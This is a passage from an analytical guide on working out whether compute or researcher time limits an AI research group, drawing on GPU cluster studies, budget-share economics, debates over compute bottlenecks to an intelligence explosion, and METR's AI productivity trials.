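About 80 percent of total waiting time arose because free chips were scattered across machines. Extra accelerators would have helped a little, but so would moving small jobs together to empty whole machines. The scheduler could also have started large jobs sooner by spreading them across more machines, but they would have run more slowly, so a short queue can coincide with slow runs. Jobs with 16 GPUs had a mean GPU utilization (by a measure like nvidia-smi's) of 44 percent on two machines and 29 percent on eight. Jeon and colleagues concluded that long jobs should often wait longer for a good position, because losing 10 or 20 percent of their speed adds more hours than the wait.

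At Microsoft, small jobs went ahead of larger ones in 38.1 percent of scheduling decisions. When the larger job needed more than four GPUs, 85 percent of these cases used idle GPUs without delaying it.

Inaccurate time limits also cause waiting. Researchers usually have to state a maximum run time when they submit a job, and the scheduler uses it to fit short jobs into gaps. If a machine is free for the next six hours, a three-hour job submitted with a 24-hour limit will not get it. If the limit is too short, the scheduler stops the job before it finishes, and the researcher may have to run it again. Run time is hard to forecast from a job's settings alone. Wang and colleagues point out that up to half of all jobs on large clusters end early, so multiplying the planned number of steps by the time per step often gives the wrong run time.

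Finally, a manager may have given other work priority. Chips a waiting job could use may sit idle because she is holding them for a large training run that starts tomorrow. That can be sensible, but buying more accelerators will not shorten the wait if the new ones go to the same reserve.

To sort waiting time by cause, an analyst can take a snapshot of the cluster every ten minutes and check, for each waiting job, whether its team has reached its quota, whether enough chips are free in total, whether those chips are close enough together, and whether they are reserved. Only waiting that occurs when no suitable chip is free anywhere is a reason to buy more. She should weight the results by the accelerator-hours each job requested, so that hundreds of small jobs don't obscure a long wait for a large one.

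### Two-day waits at 29 percent utilization

Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a Princeton University research cluster with 319 A100 GPUs in the fall of 2024. They sampled each GPU every tenth of a second and analyzed ten days in which 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs.

The median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours in the queue, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days. Yet average compute utilization across the cluster, measured as SM activity, was 29 percent, and GPU memory utilization was 16 percent. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5 percent SM activity. Longer jobs had higher utilization, but only a third of single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours averaged more than 50 percent SM activity.

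Long waits and low utilization can occur together because the scheduler allocates whole GPUs. A job that uses a twentieth of a chip still prevents other jobs from using the rest. Researchers in the queue faced a shortage of chips while most of the cluster's computing capacity went unused. More GPUs would have shortened the queue, but they would presumably have been as underused as the existing ones.

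Sheinberg and colleagues also blame inaccurate run-time estimates. Only about 20 percent of requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time, and 34.2 percent of jobs ran until they hit their time limit. Some of those were interactive sessions, or jobs that save their progress and run until the scheduler stops them, so the 34.2 percent overstates the waste. The researchers recommend that schedulers predict run times from past jobs and that several small jobs share a GPU. Three quarters of single-GPU jobs used less than 20 percent of the chip's memory at their peak and averaged less than 20 percent SM activity, which leaves room for sharing. The study did not measure the gain from sharing, and jobs that share a chip can slow each other down.

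The cluster is not typical of an AI laboratory, because chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61 percent of the GPU time and computer science 5 percent. The two-day median also comes from only 343 multi-GPU jobs over ten days of one semester.

### High utilization and idle evaluation jobs at Acme

The workload at Acme, a datacenter at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is much closer to that of a language-model group. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two of Acme's clusters, with 4,704 A100 GPUs in all, from March to August 2023. Median GPU utilization was 97 percent in Seren and 99 percent in Kalos.

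These medians are hard to interpret. Individual GPUs were mostly at either 0 or 100 percent utilization, and around 30 percent were idle. Median SM activity, which the laboratory also recorded, was about 40 percent in both clusters. By that measure, the chips were doing well under half of what they could, though no real training run comes close to 100 percent. A manager who saw only the utilization figure would conclude that the clusters were full.

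Evaluation jobs, which test a model's abilities during and after training, waited longest, although they were short and usually needed fewer than four GPUs. The laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, and gave evaluation low priority on the rest. In Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9 percent of jobs but used 0.8 percent of GPU time, while pretraining used 94 percent.

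Evaluation jobs also left their GPUs idle for part of the time they ran. The laboratory's engineers profiled a job that tested a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 percent of the time. Running the generated programs to see whether they worked took the last 19 percent, with the GPU idle, so only about half of the job needed a GPU. Some other evaluations leave the GPU idle for up to 30 minutes while they compute scores. The engineers then built a system that loads models separately, moves scoring off the GPUs and balances work across them. It finished a batch of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

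That gain barely shows in the cluster's utilization, because evaluation takes so little GPU time, but it could matter a great deal for research. If a team stops a 1,024-GPU training run six hours late because the evaluation was waiting in the queue, it wastes over 6,000 GPU-hours. In a case like this, the priority rule holds up the research. Evaluation in Kalos occupied no more than about 19 of its 2,416 GPUs on average, so giving it priority would have slowed pretraining very little.

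The Acme engineers are doubtful about GPU sharing, which Sheinberg and colleagues recommend for Princeton. Half of the GPUs in Kalos used more than 75 percent of their memory, so a second job would rarely have fit. The advice differs because the workloads differ, so a group should check its own GPU memory use before adopting either policy.

### Newer records, and clusters that run agents

The Japanese cluster's 800 GPUs served a single language-model project from December 2024 to March 2025, so no other team competed for them. GPU utilization still depended strongly on job size. The median was 98.4 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 machines, but 23.4 percent for jobs on one machine and 17.7 percent for jobs on two, probably because much of the work in these small jobs was data preparation and evaluation. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9 percent of all jobs, so an average over jobs would make the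 cluster look badly run. But they used only 1.8 percent of GPU time, and eliminating all their low-utilization hours would have recovered about 1 percent of the total.

The project's work shifted within months from large training runs to medium-sized fine-tuning, so an audit from January would have been a poor guide to the workload in March.

Clusters that run AI agents need other measures, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for something outside the chip. According to *SAGA* (2026), an agent waits about 50 milliseconds for code running on the same machine and can wait more than 30 seconds for a web service. The server has to either keep the agent's working state in GPU memory during the wait or recompute it afterwards. For an agent with 32,000 tokens of context on a model with about 70 billion parameters, that state takes 2 to 12 gigabytes.

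Memory can therefore run out while the processors are idle. For example, a hypothetical server with 160 gigabytes free can hold twenty agents that use 8 gigabytes each. If all twenty are waiting for their tests to finish, SM activity is zero, but there is no room for another agent. A group that sees low SM activity on such a server should check memory before concluding that it has spare inference compute.

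The most recent records come from two clusters that serve a commercial coding agent, each with at least thousands of accelerators. *SMetric* (2026) covers two peak hours on May 29, 2026. The records give each request's arrival time, session, turn number and whether a person or the agent triggered it. The requests carried no session label, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. A research group that runs its own agents would do well to save these labels from the start. It could then divide the gaps in each session into time spent on tools, in the queue and waiting for a person, and so distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of researchers' attention. The group needs its own figures because customers of a commercial product may behave differently from researchers.

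Ordinary scheduler records don't show how a group's accelerator time divides between experimental compute and inference compute for research. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to study language-model serving from the records of 500,000 jobs on a university-style shared cluster. The database held utilization and how each job ended, but not which model it ran or how fast. Only 903 jobs were recognizable as serving a language model, and the researchers chose not to read users' job scripts for privacy reasons. A group can avoid this problem by having people pick a label when they submit a job, such as experiment, evaluation, agents, debugging or interactive session. Wang and colleagues use a language model to identify each job's model, dataset and training settings from its source code and logs. The same method could probably label old jobs, if researchers agree.

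### Auditing idle reservations

An idle reservation is a set of chips that a job holds and does not use. The audit takes an analyst about a week:

1. She exports four weeks of scheduler records, with each job's owner, number of chips, submission, start and end times, time limit and final state.
2. She matches every job to the particular chips it ran on. Sheinberg and colleagues ran their monitor for several months but could analyze only the last ten days, because they had no precise match for the rest.
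3. She adds SM activity for each chip, minute by minute. Readings every tenth of a second produced about 1.5 gigabytes a day per machine at Princeton, and an audit of idle reservations does not need such detail.
4. She marks every stretch of more than an hour in which all of a job's chips had almost no SM activity. A shorter limit would catch evaluation jobs that are computing their scores.
5. She ranks the stretches by accelerator-hours and asks the owners of the largest ones what happened.

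The owners' answers matter because different causes need different remedies. One researcher forgot to close an interactive session. Another's program crashed without ending the job. A third kept her chips over the weekend because she expected to wait two days for new ones, and she will keep doing this until the queue gets shorter or she can get a machine quickly for interactive work. If the group cuts off idle jobs, she may run a meaningless program to keep her chips busy, and the records will then overstate how much useful work the cluster is doing.

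At Princeton, jobs that never used their GPUs held 2.82 percent of reserved GPU time. Jobs longer than eight hours accounted for three quarters of that. There were only about 44 of them in ten days, few enough that someone could have written to their owners in an afternoon. At the same rate, 13 of the invented group's roughly 460 reserved accelerators would be tied up this way, at a cost of about $285,000 a year.

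This is worth recovering but small beside the 36 percent of hours that the group's jobs reserve but don't use. Most of that loss probably occurs inside running jobs, when chips wait for data, the network or one another. Sheinberg and colleagues describe a 16-GPU job that filled its network connection and left its GPUs idle one second in every seven for 12 hours. To find such jobs, the analyst ranks all jobs by inactive accelerator-hours and asks an engineer to look at the top ten. Readings every tenth of a second help because readings every ten seconds average out the gaps.

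Failed runs should be examined separately, by both number and GPU time lost. At Microsoft, many failures came from simple errors in code or settings, and one engineer submitted a long series of jobs that all ran out of memory in the same way. Jeon and colleagues suggest trying each job on a single GPU first. At Acme, hardware and network faults caused only 11 percent of the failures in the logs, but those jobs accounted for more than 82 percent of the GPU time lost to failure. A group with similar logs that only counted failures would focus on its users' mistakes and could overlook the machine faults behind most of the lost time.

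### Finding runs that researchers never submitted

These records cover only submitted jobs, so they don't show suppressed demand, the runs that researchers made smaller or never submitted because they expected a refusal or a long wait. Suppressed demand can make a cluster that is far too small look large enough. At Princeton, 95 percent of jobs requested a single GPU. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the two-day waits may have pushed frustrated users toward small requests, though they note that multi-GPU programs are also harder to write. Their records are not enough to separate the two explanations.

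Refused runs are the easiest to recover, although managers often refuse quota requests in chat or meetings, and no database records those refusals. The group can log every request, including informal ones, with its size, purpose and answer. The analyst should also collect jobs that the scheduler rejected for exceeding a limit.

Shrunken runs can leave traces in the scheduler's records. For example, a researcher might cancel a waiting job for 64 chips and submit a similar one for 16 an hour later. If many jobs request exactly the maximum number of chips allowed and very few request slightly less, that suggests the limit determined their size. The group can also compare experiment plans with what ran. If a researcher planned a sweep of 20 settings at 100 accelerator-hours each but ran only 8, the cluster's records show a normal job that finished on time and omit the other 1,200 hours of demand.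 The CSET survey suggested that a shortage of compute shrinks more projects than it stops, so this category may well be the largest.

Runs that nobody submitted don't appear in the queue records, so the analyst has to ask researchers about them. A monthly form with one three-part question is enough: which runs did you decide against because of the queue or your quota, how many accelerator-hours would they have taken, and what would you have decided based on the results? The last part discourages people from padding the list.

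She can check the answers against what researchers do when the queue is short, such as after a conference deadline or over a holiday. If they submit more and larger jobs then, the long queue was probably holding them back. This evidence is imperfect because people on holiday submit fewer jobs. Giving a team extra quota for a limited time would be a cleaner test.

Queue records can exaggerate demand as well. Some researchers submit the same job twice, hoping one copy starts early, or ask for 32 chips because they expect to get 16. The analyst should remove duplicates and compare the number of chips requested for each job with the number the researcher used when free to choose. A request for 32 chips counts as demand for 16 if the job ran equally well on 16.

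Even a careful list will probably be too short, because long-serving researchers have adapted to the cluster. As with the interviews, new hires' answers are worth reading separately.

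## Reading the constraint from budgets and prices

A group's budget is also evidence of which resource binds, because whoever drew it up had to decide whether another million dollars should go to accelerators or salaries. If they decided well, the split reflects how much each input adds to research. Budgets are easy to obtain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes compute's share of R&D spending as an indicator of how much research work AI has taken over, and rates this measure highly feasible because companies already track R&D spending for budgeting and tax.

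### Why a cost share can equal an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues prove that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity if the organization produces its output as cheaply as possible.

1. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. If a dollar of accelerator time added more than a dollar of researcher time, the organization could move a dollar across and get more output for the same money. So one more unit of an input adds k × p to output, where p is the input's price and k is the output from one more dollar, which is the same for every input.
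2. An input's elasticity is the output from one more unit, times the quantity X in use, divided by total output Y. Putting in the result of step 1 gives k × pX / Y. Since pX is what the organization spends on the input, elasticities are proportional to spending.
3. With constant returns to scale, one percent more of everything raises output by one percent, so the elasticities add up to 1. Then k / Y must equal 1 divided by total spending, and each elasticity equals pX divided by total spending, which is the input's cost share.

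If doubling every input less than doubles output, the elasticities add up to less than 1. Each elasticity is then smaller than its input's cost share, but the ratio of any two elasticities still equals the ratio of the corresponding cost shares.

If an organization meets the proof's condition, an extra dollar yields the same return whatever it is spent on, so no resource binds more than another when they are compared by equal sums of money. If the condition fails, cost shares may be far from the elasticities. A budget can therefore identify a binding constraint only in combination with a separate estimate of the elasticities.

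### 41 percent and 64 percent

The invented group spends $11.2 million of its $27.2 million budget on accelerators, a cost share of 41 percent. The head's answers about doubling each resource gave elasticities of 0.58 for compute and 0.32 for staff, so compute accounts for 64 percent of their sum. Either the group buys too little compute, or her answers are wrong.

If she is right, the formula fitted to her answers implies that the group should spend about 62 percent of its $27.2 million on compute, with 26 researchers and 766 accelerators instead of 40 and 512. Output would be about 9 percent higher. That gain is worth having, but nobody would notice its absence because the group's output varies more than that from one quarter to the next. A budget can be far from the best mix without a noticeable loss, so the current 41 percent share for compute is weak evidence against her.

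Suppose the budget is right, and that doubling both resources would still multiply output by 1.9. She should then have answered about 1.46 for twice the staff and 1.30 for twice the compute, but she said 1.25 and 1.5. People could easily misjudge an imaginary doubling by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that when a firm doesn't optimize, its cost shares can be read as its own beliefs about what each input adds. The two percentages would then be the beliefs of two people, or of one person on two occasions. The analyst should ask whoever set the budget how they arrived at it. The 41 percent deserves some weight if they compared a specific cluster with specific hires, but very little if they added 10 percent to last year's figures.

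### What four labs' spending implies about substitution

A single budget can't show how easily people and accelerators replace each other, but a series of budgets might, because prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

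When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab uses more compute per employee. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is the slope of the line relating log(K/H) to log(w/r). Each lab has its own intercept, so a lab that has always used a lot of compute per person doesn't distort the slope.

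This equation ignores the size of the models. Researchers who study larger models often need larger experiments, so the same accelerator time buys fewer of them. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu assume that labs combine people with experiments near the size of their largest models. A lab can run more of these if it has more research compute, and fewer if its training runs are bigger. That adds a term for training compute, T:

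ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The raw-compute version gives σ = 2.58, which would make people and compute strong substitutes. The frontier-experiment version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and σ = 0 would mean that research needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price changes. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while wages fell as a share of spending. When an input gets cheaper and takes a larger share of the budget, buyers must be using it in place of something else. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. When an input gets more expensive and still takes a larger share of the budget, buyers must find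 it hard to replace.

The invented group's estimate of σ depends on whether compute is measured in accelerator-hours or experiments. Suppose the price of accelerator time halves, wages and headcount stay the same, and the group raises its compute spending from $11.2 million to $16 million. It now uses 2.86 times as many accelerator-hours per researcher, so σ is about 1.5. If each experiment also uses eight times as many accelerator-hours as before, it costs four times as much, and the group runs 0.36 times as many experiments per researcher, which gives a σ of about 0.74.

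Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for feedback between prices and demand | 2.77 | 0.13 |

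The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, which makes people and compute mild complements, so the finding that they are substitutes depends on how compute is priced. The frontier-experiment estimates stay near zero or below, though this is less reassuring than it looks.

The research compute data are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, by The Information, that OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 was a third of its training compute spending, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They warn that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments a constant, so the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is probably much of the reason the equation explains 98 percent of the variation.

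The headcounts also don't separate researchers from other staff. Reliable wages come only from the accounts of DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI, so Whitfill and Wu took the rest from job postings and salary websites. They had to guess which chips each lab was using. A reader of an early draft calculated that their figures put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, though the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error doesn't bias the slope if its size is unrelated to prices. This is correct, but nobody can check whether that condition holds.

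### Whether compute limits come early or late

These estimates bear on a dispute about how much abundant AI labor could speed up research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Sceptics reply that new ideas require experiments, which require compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's sceptical argument that if insight and experiments are complements, any acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it turned to other industries, where complements are common. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch concluded that a similar value would end the acceleration before efficiency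 had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, translates the elasticity into a maximum speed. Suppose both inputs matter equally at the start, compute stays fixed and labor grows without limit. With an elasticity of 0.7, research never goes more than about six times as fast as today. The table applies his formula to several values, including smaller increases in labor:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
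|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, which leaves elasticities between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, he argues, limited compute makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so it would slow an explosion mostly in its late stages.

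He sets the manufacturing figure aside for several reasons. It comes from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, so applying it to a thousandfold change is guesswork. It measures the effect of more workers, while AI researchers might also become smarter and faster. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around an input that has become plentiful. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of running smaller experiments or stopping them early. He seems to give the most weight to the argument that AI research has several routes to progress, so a shortage of compute would have to block all of them.

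Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but the number of researchers also grew greatly over that decade, which may have made up for the lost experiments.

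Much of his case rests on his own sense of how fast research could go, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He calls the note rough and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year, despite the limits on compute. Epoch had no measurement either, because it borrowed its number from an industry that works very differently.

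Whitfill and Wu published their estimates a few months later, and these are compatible with both sides of the dispute. At an elasticity of 2.58, there is no maximum speed. At an elasticity of zero, extra labor adds nothing if the two inputs start in balance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, interprets their range as running from fixed proportions to substitutes. He uses 0.61 in his own model, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but the model leaves out experimental compute, so it doesn't resolve the dispute either.

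The formula fitted to the invented group's answers has an elasticity of 0.89, so output can't exceed about 24 times today's level no matter how many researchers join. That limit would matter if the group planned to run thousands of AI agents on its current chips.

### What is public about research spending

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch started from The Information's projections of the company's total compute bill and subtracted its own estimate of what the released models cost to train. It calls estimates based on these projections quite uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite later work that found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo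 3 models.

The estimate implies that research compute was nine times training compute, while Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for the same company in the same year. The press figures they used probably counted many experimental runs as training. A constant error of this kind would not change their slope, but the ratio depends heavily on which runs are labeled as training. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. That is 41 percent of combined spending on salaries and research compute if research compute was $1 billion, and 12 percent if it was Epoch's $5 billion.

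No public figure exists for the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that coding inference's share of research compute grew a hundredfold, but this doesn't show how large the share is now. It must have started below 1 percent, since a share can't exceed 100 percent, and it could have grown from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.3 to 30. OpenAI adds that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own.

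If the invented group spent 1 percent of its compute bill on inference, that would be $112,000, about a quarter of one researcher's cost. At 30 percent, it would be $3.4 million, the cost of eight researchers. If the group chose its spending well, the elasticity of inference compute would be 0.004 at 1 percent and 0.12 at 30 percent. Cunningham and colleagues need this share to estimate how much research speeds up when models improve, because the effect is proportional to it in their model. They ask AI companies to publish it.

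The missing figure also makes compute's total share hard to interpret. The share rises when agents take over work from people, because accelerators are replacing researchers' time, but it also rises when experiments get bigger and each researcher needs more accelerators. A group reading its own budget should therefore list experimental compute and inference compute separately.

### Why spending may not follow value

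A comment on the early draft of Whitfill and Wu's analysis tested the cost-share rule on Anthropic. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and that doubling its GPUs would multiply it by 1.18. These guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 and 0.24, so a cost-minimizing lab should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter put the actual ratio at around 0.28, about nine times lower, and suspected that one of the method's assumptions fails. One of the authors replied with the OpenAI figures of $700 million for researchers and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7. That is still about 3.5 times lower than the predicted ratio, although the comparison sets one company's spending against guesses about another.

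All the inputs to this test are guesses, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

A lab can't change its mix of resources as soon as prices change, partly because chips take time to go into operation after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if the delay is three months, and only 12 million if it is six. Large supply contracts also build up over several years, so a lab's compute bill may reflect what managers expected two years ago.

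Epoch reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by May. If the invented group's contract still charges $2.50 per GPU-hour but a new one would charge $3.25, its compute share is 41 percent at the old price and 48 percent at the new one. The new price is the right one for deciding whether to add chips, because that is what additional GPU-hours will cost.

**Financing and customers determine what a lab buys.** Epoch reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch attributes such growth to revenue and funding, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations finance lab budgets more than current revenue does. Extra money can buy more of everything, but it distorts the mix of resources when a lab can contract for a data center faster than it can find good researchers, or when it buys chips to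 serve customers and its research teams get what is left.

Shortages distort the mix in the other direction. OpenAI describes "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". If a lab would buy more chips at the going price but can't get them, the next chip is worth more to it than the price, so compute's share of its costs understates the elasticity.

The proof requires the cost of hiring one more researcher, and an average salary that includes star pay may be far from it. Epoch notes that Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages at Meta. If the hypothetical group replaced one of its 40 people with a star paid $5 million, compute's share of its budget would fall from 41 to 35 percent, even though its research would use chips in the same way. It would be better to treat the star's judgment as a separate input with its own price.

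An ordinary hire can also cost more than her salary. Suppose the group can attract a 41st researcher only by offering $440,000, and then has to raise the other 40 researchers' pay from $400,000 to match. She costs $440,000 plus 40 raises of $40,000, or about $2 million in the first year. Such a group stops hiring while another researcher is still worth much more than $400,000, so its budget understates the value of researchers. This could explain some of the factor of nine.

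### Prices inside the organization

An internal price can avoid some of these problems because it reflects what teams would give up for a resource today. Most groups that hand out accelerators by quota have no such price, but they can create one by letting teams trade.

In the invented group, a researcher costs as much as 18 accelerators. But according to the head's answers, one more researcher would raise output by 0.8 percent and one more accelerator by 0.11 percent, so a researcher is worth about 7 accelerators. A team lead who agrees with the head should accept any offer of more than 7 accelerators for an open position, while one who thinks the budget is about right should refuse fewer than 18. The head can offer each team 12 and see which ones accept. The offer has to be real, because a team lead who expects to keep the position anyway will accept a hypothetical offer of any size.

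Teams can also trade with one another, for example by lending 20 accelerators for two weeks in return for two weeks of another team's engineer. If the exchange rates differ widely, say 5 accelerators per person in one team and 30 in another, the group should move chips between teams before it buys more. The rates indicate what the whole group lacks only once they are closer together.

A third arrangement gives each team a budget in dollars and charges for accelerator time. The group raises the hourly price until the teams' requests fit into the 86,016 hours available each week. If the requests fit only at $4 and the market price is $2.50, the group should rent more accelerators. If they fit at $1, it has too many. This works only if teams can spend the money on something else, such as contractors or data. If they instead get tokens that buy only accelerator time, they have no reason to limit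 their requests, and the price can't be compared with a salary.

Such markets have their own distortions. A team that fears losing its quota next year won't lend any of it, even when its chips are idle. With only four or five teams, one of them can hold out for a better rate. Prices jump before a conference deadline, so the group should look at prices over several months. A team also trades for what helps its own projects, which may differ from what helps the group. Reviewers' time usually has no price, so a group that trades only people and chips could miss that reviewers' time is its scarcest resource.

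Large companies allocate accelerators among divisions as well as projects. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its Gemini models. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind's models, including that use, account for slightly under half of Google's total. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 split the chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and ads, and Epoch thinks the balance has since moved toward frontier AI. These splits reflect what executives consider important, but they don't show what either side would do with another thousand chips.

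A sale to an outsider is more informative. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. xAI presumably judged that the chips were worth less in its own research and products than the rent, though a company that needs cash might accept even if they were worth more. A research group can make the same comparison for its least useful 50 accelerators, which would bring in about $1.1 million a year at $2.50 an hour each.

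## Changing one resource and measuring the effect

Interviews, budgets and trades between teams all reflect what people believe a resource is worth. A group can also change the amount of a resource and measure how its output changes. This takes months, and a group of 40 has too few teams for a precise answer, but the result doesn't depend on anyone imagining how their work would change with a cluster twice the size.

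### Who gets the extra resource, and when

Suppose the invented group has eight teams of five people, each team with a quota of 64 accelerators. The group could double the quota of four teams and compare their output with that of the other four. It should pick the four by lottery, because a manager would probably favor teams with promising projects, which would do well anyway. But even with a lottery, teams differ so much in skill and type of work that the group would learn little from comparing four with four.

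A crossover avoids this problem by comparing each team with itself. Every team works for six weeks with its normal quota and six weeks with a doubled one, and four teams, chosen by lottery, get the extra chips first. If a conference deadline raises everyone's output by 10 percent in the second period, it favors the doubled quota in four teams and the normal quota in the other four, so the two errors roughly cancel. The main drawback is carryover, because a team that loses its extra chips may spend the next three weeks analyzing runs it made with them. To reduce this effect, the group can leave two weeks between the periods or credit each result to the period in which its main run started.

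The crossover needs 256 extra accelerators for twelve weeks, which cost $1.3 million at $2.50 an hour each. The group could save the money by dividing its existing 512 chips unevenly, with 43 for each normal team and 85 for each favored one. It would then measure a doubling from a lower starting point, where extra chips probably help more.

The same design works for staff if the group lends engineers to four teams and then moves them to the other four. But an engineer may need most of six weeks to learn a team's code, so each period should last at least a quarter.

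A group that has already bought a new cluster can open it to two teams a month, in an order set by lottery. Teams accept this more readily because all of them eventually get access. The analyst should compare teams that have access with teams still waiting in the same month. If she compared each team only with its own past, she would credit the cluster with the effects of other changes, such as better coding agents. Once the last two teams join, no teams are left waiting for comparison, so this design can't measure long-run effects.

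### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best model for such a trial is a study of AI tools rather than compute. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

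The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use it. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. Similarly, a manager may know which of her projects are large and still be wrong about how much they would gain from more compute.

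A trial of compute can copy two parts of the design. First, developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into three. Becker and colleagues criticize earlier studies for counting lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can increase without increasing the work done. In their own trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, although they were slower. Second, the developers' time forecasts helped correct for chance differences in difficulty between tasks with and without AI. Tasks with AI took 34 percent longer in the raw data, but they happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19 percent.

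Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help a lot. The trial also covered only tools from February to June 2025. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, but the survey covered different people and used a different measure from the trial.

### Why the repeat went wrong

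In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR believes AI sped up developers more than it had in early 2025, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much.

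Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Because the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

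An outside analyst tried to estimate how much this selection mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speed-up of 6 percent in the data and 20 percent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speed-up, so 20 percent is not a best guess.

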